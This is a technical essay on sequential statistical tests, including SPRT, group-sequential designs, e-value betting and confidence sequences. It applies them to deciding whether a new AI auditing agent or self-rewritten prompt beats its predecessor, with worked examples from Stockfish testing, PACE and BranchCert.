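The limits on the log likelihood ratio are ±2.94, which correspond to a 5% rate for each kind of error. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0642* (2026) records a change that used the two gain settings and passed the short test after 32,000 games.

Stockfish's *Creating my first test* tells contributors to run the long test only after a change passes the short one. A change with no effect in either test has at most about a 5% chance of passing each, and so at most about a 0.25% chance of passing both. Contributors must test each idea separately, and maintainers can still reject a change that passes if it adds too much complexity. The same rules let contributors combine two small changes that narrowly failed and test them together.

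Stockfish's developers use a non-regression test, a sequential form of the non-inferiority test, for changes that simplify the code. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309* (2026) records that a change to how Stockfish finds checkmates passed the long version of this test in August 2026. The new version lost slightly more games than it won (65,943 to 65,927), but after 253,488 games the results favoured the hypothesis of +0.25 over that of −1.75 strongly enough for it to pass.

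Another case from that month shows that a test's result can depend on how its budget is defined. In Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026), a new way of training Stockfish's neural network made the engine slower. The change failed a non-regression test under ordinary clock time after 376,800 games, but passed after 22,812 when the budget counted positions searched instead of seconds. An auditing agent could likewise fail with a limit on cost and pass with a limit on the words it writes.

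The procedure also depends on people running the right test on the right code. In May 2026 the project reversed a change it had already adopted, because the two test results in the proposal belonged to different code. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641* (2026) adds that the adopted code had failed the short non-regression test and, as a meaningful change, should have undergone the stricter gain test anyway.

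Stockfish can look for gains of 2 Elo because a short game takes well under two minutes of computing, but few developers could pay for 100,000 audits. The wiki recommends wider settings for less developed engines, up to 0 and 10 Elo for engines outside the top 200. Auditing agents are probably more like these engines, since a single tool raised the AuditBench success rate by 22.5 points. A test that looks only for large gains can use fewer audits.

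### Planned looks

A group-sequential design fixes the maximum number of runs and the schedule of looks before the test begins. *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) describes it as the dominant framework in clinical trials, where the protocol sets a maximum size and every extra patient is costly. At each look, the tester calculates an ordinary test statistic from all the data so far but compares it with a stricter limit than a single-look test uses.

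Pocock's design uses the same limit at every look. For five looks and a two-sided error rate of 5%, that limit is a p-value of about 0.016. O'Brien and Fleming's limit rises from about 0.000005 at the first look to 0.041 at the fifth. Pocock's design makes it easier to stop early when the gain is large, but its maximum sample size has to be roughly a fifth larger than that of a fixed test with the same power. O'Brien and Fleming's maximum has to be only about 3% larger, because the last look is almost as powerful as a fixed test.

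A more flexible way to set the limits is alpha spending. The tester decides in advance how much of the total false acceptance risk the test may have used by each stage, and any increasing function that ends at α will do. *Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2025) uses a common function modelled on O'Brien and Fleming's limits, in which the risk spent by the time a fraction t of the data is in equals

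2 − 2Φ(z/√t).

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z is 1.96 when the total risk is 5%. This function and the usual one modelled on Pocock's limits divide the risk among four equally spaced looks as follows.

| Share of the planned data | Risk spent, O'Brien–Fleming type | Risk spent, Pocock type |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.01% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| 75% | 2.4% | 4.1% |
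| 100% | 5% | 5% |

If a batch of audits is larger or smaller than expected, the tester can calculate the risk available for that amount of data. The timing of the looks must not depend on how well the candidate is doing.

With few audits, the developer can calculate the limits exactly. Suppose the test has a maximum of 40 discordant pairs, with one look halfway. The gate accepts a candidate that wins at least 16 of the first 20 pairs, or at least 26 of all 40. A candidate no better than the incumbent passes 4.3% of the time, and one with a true share of 71.5% passes about 86% of the time. For the better candidate, 28% of all tests end in acceptance after only 20 pairs. The developer can also stop halfway if the candidate has won 10 pairs or fewer, which is called stopping for futility. This would end 59% of tests early when the candidate is no better than the incumbent, and would reduce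 the power to detect the better candidate by less than a percentage point.

This design uses about 34 discordant pairs on average for the good candidate, more than the SPRT's 23, but unlike an SPRT it has a maximum, which is 40 pairs.

The advantage over a mixture SPRT is greater, because a mixture test has to allow for a look after every result, indefinitely, and a group-sequential test for only a few looks. Even when τ is ideal for the planned maximum, the mixture formula above requires a difference of about 3.04 standard errors for a two-sided 5% test, while O'Brien and Fleming's test requires 2.04 at its fifth and last look. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, the mixture test needs about 2.2 times as many runs before the same observed difference is large enough. A developer who can keep to a schedule should therefore usually prefer planned looks.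 Without a fixed schedule, the developer needs the mixture test, because a group-sequential test has used all of its allowed false-positive risk by its last look, and adding runs after a result that just misses the threshold would break its guarantee.

### Savings in language-model evaluation

*Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022) recommended planned looks for experiments in which people compare machine translations. Evaluators apply Pocock's correction to the looks between batches and stop early when a comparison is unlikely to find a difference, so they can spend more of their budget on the pairs of systems that are hard to separate.

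In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied a Pocock design to 206 models that answer questions about images. They used existing results from a public leaderboard, with about 14,400 questions in six datasets, and weighted the datasets equally. Their procedure starts with 600 questions and adds 100 at a time. After each batch, standard clinical-trial software calculates the adjusted significance, and the test stops if the result meets a rule the user has chosen.

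The savings depended on the purpose of the test:

| Purpose | Share of the questions needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate one model's score to within 3 points | about 15% |
| Estimate it to within 1.5 points | about half |
| Decide which of two models is better, true gap above 2 points | usually 40% or less |
| Decide which is better, gap below 1.2 points | typically all |
| Decide whether a new model beats the current one by at least 2 points | 63% on average |

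The last row is the closest to a gate for auditing agents. In 100 comparisons between models from the top 15, the test stopped when it had established a 2-point gain or when such a gain had become unlikely. The 37% saving is useful but much smaller than the 80% in the paper's abstract, which is for estimating one model's score to within 2.5 points. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of efficient evaluation, notes that the savings from sequential methods depend on how difficult the comparison is.

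Arviv and colleagues also compared their sequential test with a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. Of 1,000 pairs of models, the sequential test separated 76% and the fixed sample separated 55%. The sequential test did better because it used fewer questions on easy comparisons and more on hard ones, up to all 14,400. Arviv and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed test is more powerful when both tests use the same number of questions.

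The experiments measured savings and did not check how often the method finds a difference between two equally good models. The paper also does not correct for comparing many pairs. Its method assumes independent results, an approximately normal test score and a number of looks fixed in advance. An auditing test with 40 discordant pairs would finish before this procedure's first look, so a developer would need much smaller batches and exact limits like those in the 20-and-40 design.

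## E-values and acceptance by betting

A developer who cannot keep to a schedule for checking results needs an anytime-valid test, whose error guarantee holds no matter when the tester checks the results or stops. Statisticians often build such tests as bets. The tester bets imaginary money that the candidate will win the next discordant pair, at odds that would be fair if the two versions were equally good, and accepts the candidate once the money has grown enough. PACE, Shawn's gate for AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, works this way.

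### E-values and e-processes

Suppose the tester starts with 1 unit of money and bets half of it that the candidate will win the next discordant pair. The total rises to 1.5 if the candidate wins and falls to 0.5 if it loses. When the versions are equally good, each result has a probability of 1/2, so the expected total after the bet is still 1. When the candidate is worse, the expected total is below 1.

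The total after the bet is an e-value. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. A large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, whereas a p-value must be small to be evidence against it.

An e-process is a running series of e-values that keeps this property at every stopping time, meaning any moment the tester picks using only the results so far. A bettor's running total is an e-process as long as the bettor fixes each stake before seeing the result. Choe and Arnold give the example of a bettor who turns one euro into 100. If the null hypothesis is true, this would be very surprising however cleverly the bettor plays, and it corresponds to rejecting the null hypothesis at the 1% level.

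### Ville's inequality

Ville's inequality gives "very surprising" an exact meaning. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the total ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The mixture SPRT's limit of 20 comes from setting α to 0.05.

The proof is short. Suppose the bettor stops betting once the total reaches 1/α, and otherwise continues up to the nth pair.

1. No stake has a positive expected profit, so the expected total after n pairs is at most 1.
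2. The total is never negative, and it is at least 1/α whenever the bettor has reached the limit. The expected total is therefore at least 1/α times the probability of reaching the limit within n pairs.
3. Together, these two facts mean that this probability is at most α. This is true for every n, so the probability of ever reaching the limit is also at most α.

Stopping early does not invalidate the test because it is equivalent to betting nothing on the remaining pairs, a strategy the proof already covers.

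Continuing after a pause is also safe. Suppose the budget runs out when the total is 8, and the developer finds money for more audits a month later. The tester carries the 8 forward, and if the new pairs multiply it by 2.6, the total is 20.8 and the candidate passes. Ramdas and Wang call this optional continuation and prove that it works even if somebody else designs the second experiment after seeing the first results. A group-sequential test does not allow such continuation.

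The tester must carry the old total forward and count every pair. Resetting the total to 1 after a disappointing test creates a second chance of a false acceptance, and the combined risk can approach 10%. Leaving out a few early losses voids the guarantee completely.

### The SPRT as a bet

The likelihood ratio in the SPRT is an e-process too. If the tester compares a win share of q1 with 50%, each win multiplies the ratio by 2q1 and each loss multiplies it by 2(1 − q1). These factors equal 1 + λ and 1 − λ when λ is 2q1 − 1, so staking a fraction λ of the money on every pair is the same as comparing a win share of (1 + λ)/2 with 50%. For the AuditBench share of 71.5%, λ is 0.43, which gives the factors 1.43 and 0.57 from the earlier example.

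Wald's upper limit for that example was a likelihood ratio of 16. He could set it below 20 because his test also has a lower limit, at which it rejects some good candidates. A test with an upper limit of 20 doesn't need a lower one.

### The gate in PACE

PACE runs both versions on the same tasks and ignores ties. It always uses λ = 0.5, so a win multiplies the total by 1.5 and a loss halves it. After W wins and L losses, the total is

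1.5^W × 0.5^L.

The gate accepts the candidate when the total reaches 20 and keeps the incumbent if the tasks run out first. In SPRT terms, it tests a win share of 75% against one of 50%.

Seven straight wins bring the total to 17.1 and an eighth brings it to 25.6, so eight straight wins are enough. A candidate with one loss needs 10 wins, one with two losses needs 11, and one with three needs 13. The sequence of 13 wins and 3 losses in the SPRT example ends with a total of 24.3, so PACE would accept that candidate at the 16th pair, as the SPRT did.

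The actual false acceptance rate is somewhat below 5%. If the test ends after at most 40 discordant pairs, a candidate that is no better than the incumbent passes 3.6% of the time. The rate is below 5% partly because the total usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) identifies another cause, the money left over in tests that end below 20.

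### How fast the money grows

Over many pairs, a candidate with a true win share of q wins about a fraction q of them. The logarithm of the total then changes by an average of

g = q ln(1 + λ) + (1 − q) ln(1 − λ)

per discordant pair. This is the growth rate. With λ = 0.5, it is zero when q is ln 2/ln 3, or about 63%. Below that share, the total shrinks in the long run even for a better candidate, as it did below 61% in the SPRT example.

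The typical total can shrink even though every bet on a better candidate has a positive expected profit. If the candidate wins 60% of discordant pairs, the expected total grows by 10% per pair, but the typical total shrinks by about 3% per pair, because a few very lucky sequences account for most of the expected total.

With the AuditBench rates, a win share of 63% corresponds to a gain of about 14 points in the success rate, so PACE's default bet would miss most smaller gains. With a maximum of 40 discordant pairs, the chance of accepting a candidate is about 74% if its true win share is 71.5%, about 23% if it is 60%, and only about 10% if it is 55%. Even with unlimited audits, the candidate with a 55% share has at most a 16% chance of ever reaching the acceptance threshold of 20.

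A smaller stake would find these candidates. The growth rate is highest where its derivative with respect to λ is zero:

q/(1 + λ) = (1 − q)/(1 − λ), which gives λ = 2q − 1.

Gamblers call this the Kelly bet. Staking about twice the Kelly bet removes nearly all the growth, and staking more than that makes the total shrink. The number of discordant pairs needed to pass is approximately ln 20 divided by the growth rate.

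| True win share | Best fixed bet | Pairs needed with the best bet | Pairs needed with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.10 | 600 | total shrinks |
| 60% | 0.20 | 150 | total shrinks |
| 65% | 0.30 | 66 | 143 |
| 71.5% | 0.43 | 31 | 32 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 16 | 16 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 8 | 10 |

PACE's bet is close to ideal for true win shares between about 70% and 80%. A developer who expects smaller gains should lower it.

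### Betting when the gain is unknown

The best bet depends on the win share, which the tester doesn't yet know. The tester can adapt each bet to the results so far. Ville's inequality still holds, because its proof only requires the tester to choose each bet before seeing the next result.

The simplest adaptive rule sets the stake to 2q − 1, using the observed win share as q. The stake needs a cap because if the candidate wins the first two pairs, the observed share is 100% and the rule stakes everything. One loss would then reduce the wealth to zero, and the test could never accept the candidate. Ramdas and Wang describe a version that bets nothing on the first pair and suggest one half as a default cap. The stake must also not go below zero, because a negative stake is a bet on the incumbent and the gate could then accept a candidate for losing.

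In the 16-pair example, the two methods develop as follows.

| Discordant pairs | Results | Total with λ = 0.5 | Total with adaptive bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2 wins | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| 3 | loss | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| 4–6 | 3 wins | 3.80 | 2.25 |
| 7 | loss | 1.90 | 1.13 |
| 8–11 | 4 wins | 9.61 | 5.42 |
| 12 | loss | 4.81 | 2.71 |
| 13–16 | 4 wins | 24.33 | 13.73 |

With adaptive betting, a candidate needs one more win to pass, but a candidate with a true share of 55% would eventually pass because the bets would settle near 0.10.

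Another solution is to split the starting money among several fixed bets, for example a third each on λ = 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, and add up the results. This is the mixture SPRT in betting terms. With these three bets, accepting a candidate with a share of 71.5% takes at most about 12 more discordant pairs than with λ = 0.5 alone.

Bets can also test whether the new version is better by more than a margin m. Let D be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Multiplying the total by 1 + λ(D − m) after every pair gives an e-process for the null hypothesis that the true gain is m or less. Unlike the SPRT, this test does not require the tester to know the share of discordant pairs.

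With a margin of 5 points and λ = 0.4, a win multiplies the total by 1.38, a loss by 0.58 and a tie by 0.98. Ties now count slightly against the candidate because they are evidence that the gain is small. In a non-inferiority test with a tolerance of 2 points, m is −0.02 and each tie multiplies the total by 1.008. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) uses a non-inferiority bet of this kind in a gate for self-improving agents.

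### Betting under a deadline

The Kelly bet is best for a test that can go on indefinitely, but an audit has a limited budget. Voráček and Orabona (2025) observed that when the number of results is capped, each bet should depend on how many results remain and how far the bettor's total is from the rejection threshold. In *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing*, Taga, Oymak and Shekhar (2026) found that a bettor who is on schedule to reach the threshold should stay close to the Kelly bet, one who is behind should bet more, and one who is ahead should bet less.

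In one of their examples, the true share is 60%, and the total is 1 with 20 results remaining. The Kelly bet of 0.2 has less than a 0.1% chance of bringing the total to 20 before the results run out, while a bet of 0.75 has a chance of about 13%. In another example, a bettor who is ahead of schedule raises the chance of finishing from 97.0% to 99.9% by cutting the Kelly bet by a quarter.

The true share is unknown in practice, so Taga and colleagues trained a neural network on 500,000 simulated tests to choose between half the estimated Kelly bet, the full bet and the largest allowed bet. They tried it without retraining on six sets of real measurements of DNA and humidity, with at most 100 observations. In five of the six sets, it was more likely than the other methods to reject a false null hypothesis by the deadline.

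Large bets make sense only if the deadline is final. With a stake of 0.75, three losses reduce the total to 1/64 of its value, leaving almost nothing to carry forward if more audits are funded later.

### What an e-value of 20 means

An e-value of 20 means that the tester has multiplied the starting money by 20 in a game that was fair or unfavourable under the null hypothesis. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the running total reaches that level in at most 5% of tests, however often the tester checks it.

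The probability that a candidate with an e-value of 20 is better also depends on how many proposals are good, so the e-value alone does not give odds of 20 to 1 in its favour. Suppose that every candidate has a true win share of either 50% or 75%. An e-value of exactly 20 from PACE then means that the results are 20 times as probable under 75% as under 50%. In Hu and Tang's range, between 4% and 39% of proposals are good, so the probability that this one is good is about 45% at the low end and about 93% at the high end.

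An e-value does not measure the size of the gain. Even a candidate with a tiny advantage will reach an e-value of 20 if the bets are small and the test is long enough. A low e-value does not show that the versions are equally good, because the bets may have been too large. With PACE's bet, the total halves about every five discordant pairs in the long run if the candidate wins exactly half of them. Wang, Agrawal and Ramdas (2026), in *Almost sure null bankruptcy of testing-by-betting strategies*, examine what happens to such totals when the null hypothesis is true.

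The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, so an e-value of 20 gives a p-value of 0.05. But an e-value of 20 is usually stronger evidence than an ordinary p-value of 0.05. Ramdas and Wang compare a p-value to the payout from a bet chosen with hindsight, whereas an e-value comes from bets made in advance. Eight straight wins give an ordinary p-value of 0.004, but PACE's total after those wins, 25.6, converts to a p-value of 0.039. A test planned for exactly eight pairs would accept a candidate with seven wins and one loss, at a p-value of 0.035, while PACE's total would be 8.5.

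The stricter requirement reduces power. For a candidate with a true win share of 71.5% and a maximum of 40 discordant pairs, PACE has 74% power, compared with about 86% for an ordinary 5% test of all 40 pairs. But PACE uses about 26 discordant pairs on average, while the ordinary test always uses 40. The design with looks at 20 and 40 pairs also has about 86% power and uses about 34 pairs on average. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that planned looks can be more powerful than a single e-value limit when the tester knows the schedule in advance.

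Some e-processes keep all the power of a fixed-size test. Taga and colleagues cite a method by Koning and Van Meer that turns a fixed-size test into one that the tester can monitor continuously. For the 40-pair test, which requires 26 wins, the tester can calculate after each pair how likely the candidate would be to reach 26 wins if the remaining pairs were coin tosses. Dividing that probability by 0.05 gives an e-process. It reaches 20 only when the candidate has 26 wins, so the test keeps its 86% power but lasts about 36 pairs on average for the good candidate. The developer must therefore choose between power at the deadline and the chance to finish early.

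### PACE's experiments

Shawn tested the gate on small versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The models solved school arithmetic problems, and in each round a separate model proposed one change to their instructions. The gate compared versions on 40 development problems. Shawn checked each accepted change on another 120 problems, which the gate never used, to see whether it had helped.

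In the controlled setting, Shawn put a harmful instruction into the prompt, so that removing it was the one large improvement available. Greedy acceptance, which keeps any change that raises the score, removed the instruction but also accepted other changes. Each row below averages five runs with different random seeds.

| Model and rule | Changes accepted per run | Share that did not help | Gain in accuracy |
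|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 57 points |
| 1.5 billion, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 points |
| 3 billion, greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 54 points |
| 3 billion, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 points |

The 20-point difference for the larger model is uncertain because greedy acceptance's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 30 points, compared with 4 for PACE. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, PACE also used 18% fewer evaluations (1,712 instead of 2,080).

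The noisy setting had no planted improvement, and the models gave partly random answers. Shawn ran each combination of model and rule with three seeds. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, most of them spurious, as described earlier. PACE made one change in total across the three runs with each of the two smaller models, and none with the largest. Both changes appear to have been spurious.

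These results are good evidence against greedy acceptance but weaker evidence for betting in particular. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did just as well in the controlled setting, and it also accepted fewer than one change per run in the noisy setting. Ten correct acceptances in ten controlled runs are too few to establish a low error rate, because that result would not be very surprising even if a quarter of the gate's acceptances were false in the long run.

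The planted improvement was also very large, at 57 points. If each of the 40 problems counts once, a candidate must lead by at least eight problems, or 20 points, to pass. Even a 1% error level requires a lead of only 12 problems, or 30 points. The size of the improvement probably explains why PACE found it at every error level and pool size that Shawn tried. When Shawn planted a smaller improvement of about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average and greedy acceptance gained all 18, although 17% of the greedy changes were false.

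Shawn tested only changes to prompts, using one family of models and one proposer. Repeating the experiments on two other sets of questions gave similar results. Changes to an auditing agent's tools and scaffold may behave differently. The 5% guarantee applies to each candidate separately, and Gao and colleagues contrast this with a limit on errors over the whole series of changes. The guarantee also does not cover reusing the same 40 problems to develop later candidates.

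Shawn advises against using the gate when true gains are likely to be tiny and missing one would be worse than accepting a useless change. In that case, he recommends a higher error level or more development problems.

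## Confidence sequences and stopping when the estimate is precise enough

An e-value gate can show that a new auditing agent is better without showing by how much. The size of the gain matters for a safety tool, because a developer who knows only that the new agent beats one with a 35% success rate cannot tell whether it still misses most hidden behaviours. A confidence sequence gives a range for the true gain after every pair of audits, and the developer can stop testing whenever the range is narrow enough for the decision.

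### An interval that stays valid at every look

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define a 95% confidence sequence as a series of intervals, one after each result, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval makes a weaker promise. If θ is the true gain and I(n) is the interval after n pairs, the two promises are:

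- **Ordinary interval:** for each n separately, the probability that I(n) contains θ is at least 95%.
- **Confidence sequence:** the probability that I(n) contains θ for every n is at least 95%.

Recalculating an ordinary 95% confidence interval after each batch is another form of peeking, with the same error rates as repeated two-sided tests. After 100 looks, there is about a 37% chance that at least one of the intervals has missed the true value. With a 95% confidence sequence, that chance is at most 5%, however many looks there are.

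Howard and colleagues also prove that the guarantee holds at a time chosen after seeing the data. A developer could search the whole record for the interval most favorable to the candidate, and that interval would still contain the true gain with at least 95% probability. After an early stop, the estimate is still too high on average, but the interval's guarantee still holds.

### Turning bets into an interval

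A tester can build a confidence sequence by betting against every possible value at the same time. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, set out the procedure:

1. For each possible value, start a separate e-process with 1 unit of money, using bets that would be fair if that value were the true one.
2. Update all the totals after each result.
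3. Rule out a value once its total reaches 20.
4. Report the remaining values as the interval.

Only the bet against the true value can cause an error, and by Ville's inequality, the chance that this bet ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester therefore doesn't need to correct for running so many bets.

In the earlier example of 16 discordant pairs with 13 wins and 3 losses, suppose the bettor spreads the starting money evenly over all win shares from 0 to 100%, as in a mixture SPRT. The bettor's total for an assumed share is then the average likelihood of the results over all shares, divided by their likelihood under the assumed share.

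| Assumed win share | Total after 16 pairs | Still in the interval? |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 72 | No |
| 50% | 6.9 | Yes |
| 80% | 0.24 | Yes |
| 99% | 120 | No |

The full interval runs from 45% to 98%, so it still contains 50%, although PACE would already have accepted this candidate. PACE bets everything on a win share of 75%, while this bettor also bets on shares below 50%. A developer who wants only a yes or no answer will usually get it sooner from a single well-chosen bet.

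### How wide the intervals are

For the gain in the success rate there is a closed formula. With each pair again scored as 1, −1 or 0 for a win, a loss or a tie, the interval after n pairs is the average score plus or minus

√((n + ρ) ln((n + ρ)/(α²ρ))) / n.

This is the normal-mixture boundary, based on a method by the statistician Herbert Robbins. For a 95% sequence, α is 0.05. The tester chooses ρ before the test, and ρ determines the sample size at which the sequence compares best with an ordinary interval. When α is 0.05, that size is about 8.2 times ρ.

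The table compares the formula with an ordinary interval for a sample size fixed in advance. Both allow for the largest variance such scores can have.

| Pairs | Ordinary 95% interval | Sequence tuned for 100 pairs | Sequence tuned for 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±19.6 points | ±30.4 points | ±38.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±6.2 points | ±10.3 points | ±9.6 points |

At the sample size it was tuned for, the confidence sequence is about 1.55 times as wide as the ordinary confidence interval, so it needs about 2.4 times as many pairs to reach the same width. Tuning for too small a sample widens the sequence only slightly. At 1,000 pairs, the sequence tuned for 100 is 0.7 points wider on each side than one tuned for 1,000. Tuning for too large a sample widens it more, so a developer who is unsure how long the test will run should choose ρ for a fairly short one.

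The closed formula uses only the fact that each score lies between −1 and 1, so it has to allow for the most variable case, in which there are no ties and wins and losses are equally common. Audits produce many ties, so their scores vary less. With the AuditBench success rates, the standard deviation of a score is 0.69, compared with a maximum of 1.

Betting directly on the scores, as in the e-value test with a margin, can make the interval narrower. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas point out that these bets are exactly fair when the assumed average is the true one. The process behind the closed formula loses money on average even then, especially when the scores vary little, so it takes longer to rule out false values. A bettor can also stake more when the scores so far have varied little. In Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's simulations, the betting intervals were about as wide as the others for fair coin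 tosses and much narrower for lopsided scores with little variation.

By a rough calculation, if the observed gain stays at 22.5 points, the closed formula tuned for 100 pairs rules out a gain of zero after about 185 pairs. An interval that used the true standard deviation of 0.69 would need about 90. A real betting method has to estimate the variance from the data as they arrive, so it would need somewhat more than 90.

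The saving should be larger for false alarms on clean models, where both versions usually get the same result. However, Howard and colleagues found that putting the observed variance into the closed formula to get this saving can make the intervals too narrow. When they simulated an event with a true rate of 1%, the intervals missed that rate too often. A method that allowed for uncertainty about the variance kept its guarantee, and its intervals were only slightly wider in large samples.

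### Accept, reject or undecided

With a margin, a confidence sequence leads to one of three verdicts. Suppose a candidate must gain at least 5 points.

| Interval for the true gain | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 7 to 31 points | Accept |
| −12 to 3 points | Reject as not good enough |
| −4 to 18 points | Undecided: run more pairs, or keep the incumbent if the budget has run out |

A rejection is more informative here than in the earlier gates, which often reject candidates with small but real gains. With a confidence sequence, the developer rejects a candidate only when the data have ruled out a gain as large as the margin. The developer can therefore tell a poor candidate from one with too few audits, and can later continue the undecided candidate's sequence with more pairs.

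For any given true gain, only one of the two firm verdicts can be wrong. A developer who wants to limit the probability of each kind of error to 5% can therefore use a roughly 90% confidence sequence, which is about 9% narrower than a 95% one.

The developer can compare the same interval with several margins, including ones chosen after seeing the data, without raising the error rate. The developer should still fix the acceptance margin in advance, because otherwise they can always pass an undecided candidate by switching to a weaker claim.

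Stopping at a fixed precision takes many more pairs than stopping at a verdict. To estimate the gain to within 5 points, the closed formula needs about 3,700 pairs, even when tuned for that size. With a standard deviation of 0.69, an ideal version of it would need about 1,700. A large gain can be shown to exceed a 5-point margin with far fewer pairs, while the interval is still wide.

The tester can also narrow the interval by keeping only the values that no earlier interval excluded. This intersection is valid as long as the true gain stays the same. If the true gain changes, for example because a provider updates the model behind the agent, the intersection may become empty, which is a useful warning of the change. Howard and colleagues consider it more sensible to use only the latest interval in that case.

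### A fixed list of tasks, or all tasks of that kind

A confidence sequence can support either a claim about all tasks of a certain kind or a weaker claim about a fixed list of tasks, such as the 56 AuditBench targets. The broader claim requires the tested tasks to be a random sample of all tasks of that kind, and some uncertainty remains however many the developer tests. If the claim is only about the fixed list and each version has one recorded result per target, no uncertainty remains once the developer has seen every result.

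For a fixed list, the tester draws tasks in random order without repeating any, which statisticians call sampling without replacement. Every result then reveals something about the tasks that remain. Suppose the list has N tasks, the assumed total score is m, and the first t − 1 tasks have a total score of S. The next score then has an expected value of

(m − S) / (N − t + 1).

For example, suppose the assumption being tested is that the candidate will be 5 wins ahead after all 100 tasks, but after 40 tasks it is already 12 ahead. For the assumption to hold, the remaining 60 tasks would have to total −7, an average of about −0.12 each. The tester bets that the average will be higher, so even a tie, which scores 0, now counts as evidence against the assumption.

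*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) includes formulas for how much a fixed list of tasks narrows the interval. In one of them, the interval after n of N tasks is n/(n + A) times as wide as it would be for an unlimited population, where A is the sum of (i − 1)/(N − i + 1) for i from 1 to n. With a list of 1,000 tasks, this makes the interval 5% narrower after 100 tasks, 28% narrower after 500 and 61% narrower after 900. The benefit is small until the tester has run a large part of the list.

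Even so, a clear difference can show up early. In one example, an urn held 650 green balls and 350 red ones. After 61 draws, the confidence sequence showed that most of the balls were green.

### Deciding a whole batch with BranchCert

Self-improving systems often propose several candidates at once. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents BranchCert, a gate for deciding on a whole batch using only part of its score table. The table has one row for the incumbent, one for each candidate, and one column for each task. Each cell takes one run to fill and records a success or a failure. A candidate qualifies if it gains enough on the tasks it is meant to improve and does not lose too much on a group of control tasks.

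BranchCert has three verdicts: accept a named candidate, declare that none is good enough, or remain undecided when the budget runs out. It works as follows:

1. For each group of tasks, draw one random order and use it for the incumbent and all the candidates.
2. Run the incumbent on a task only when some candidate first reaches that task, and use the result in every comparison.
3. Update a confidence sequence, without replacement, for each candidate's gain on each group.
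4. Accept a candidate once its lower limits meet every requirement, and drop it once an upper limit falls short of any requirement.
5. If every candidate has dropped out, declare that none is good enough.

The error limit applies to the decision about the whole batch. Half of it covers accepting an unqualified candidate, which could happen with any of the K candidates. The other half covers wrongly declaring that none qualifies, which can happen only if the test excludes a qualified candidate because of an error on at least one of the Q groups of tasks. With a total limit of 5%, eight candidates and two groups, a bet must reach 320 to support acceptance but only 80 to exclude a candidate.

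A second version of the test also uses scores from earlier generations. The tester predicts how each candidate will compare with the incumbent on each task, mainly from how hard that task was for earlier versions of the agent, and then bets only on the differences between the results and the predictions. A bad prediction makes the test longer but does not raise the error limit, as long as the tester finalizes it before drawing the order.

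Wang and colleagues tested the gate on six chains in which a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, rewrote its own system prompt. Each chain had eight generations of eight candidates. A candidate had to gain at least 2 points on 1,500 mathematics problems and lose no more than 2 points on 1,500 general-knowledge questions. The full table for each generation had 27,000 cells. The researchers recorded all 48 tables in full and replayed the gate on each in eight random orders, for a total of 384 replays.

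| Method | Average share of the table used |
|---|---|
| Assume the best and worst possible values for all missing scores | 39.9% |
| BranchCert without earlier scores | 23.2% |
| BranchCert with earlier scores | 19.4% |

Both versions of BranchCert reached a correct verdict in every replay. In 41 of the 48 generations, that verdict was that no candidate was good enough. Most of the effort in gating a self-improving agent may therefore go into rejecting candidates, so a quick and reliable way to reject them would be valuable.

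By comparison, another rule accepted the first candidate that beat the incumbent on three random problems with no loss on a few control questions. This rule accepted an unqualified candidate in 57.8% of replays. In separate live runs with equal budgets, a loop using BranchCert completed 12 generations, while a loop that scored every cell completed four. The BranchCert loop finished 5.9 points higher in mathematics, but there were only three repetitions, and the difference was barely larger than twice the standard error (5.8 points).

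BranchCert reduced testing less on HELM Lite, a public collection of language-model test results. Wang and colleagues assembled batches of ten models close to the incumbent in accuracy. Without predictions, BranchCert used 38.2% of each table and gave wrong verdicts in 2 of 384 replays. When they kept the tasks in a fixed order instead of shuffling them, BranchCert used 27.7% but was wrong in 20.8% of the replays it decided. The first tasks in a fixed list may not be typical of the rest, and a test that stops early may never reach the others. Without sharing the incumbent's results across comparisons, BranchCert would have used 87.9% of a table instead of 38.2%.

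BranchCert guarantees a limit on the chance that its verdict contradicts the full recorded table, but that table might not be representative of other tasks. Wang and colleagues checked this separately by testing the first and last prompts of each chain on 500 new mathematics problems. The last prompts scored 4.9 points higher on average, with a standard error of 1.9. One chain improved by 13.8 points, and the other five by about 3 points on average.

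The recorded table can also differ from a second run of the same tasks. About 6% of the scores changed when the answers were generated again with settings meant to make them repeatable. Audits vary far more. If an agent succeeds on a target in a quarter of its runs, two runs will have different outcomes about 38% of the time. A BranchCert verdict on a table with one audit per cell would show which version did better in those audits, but another set might favour the other version.

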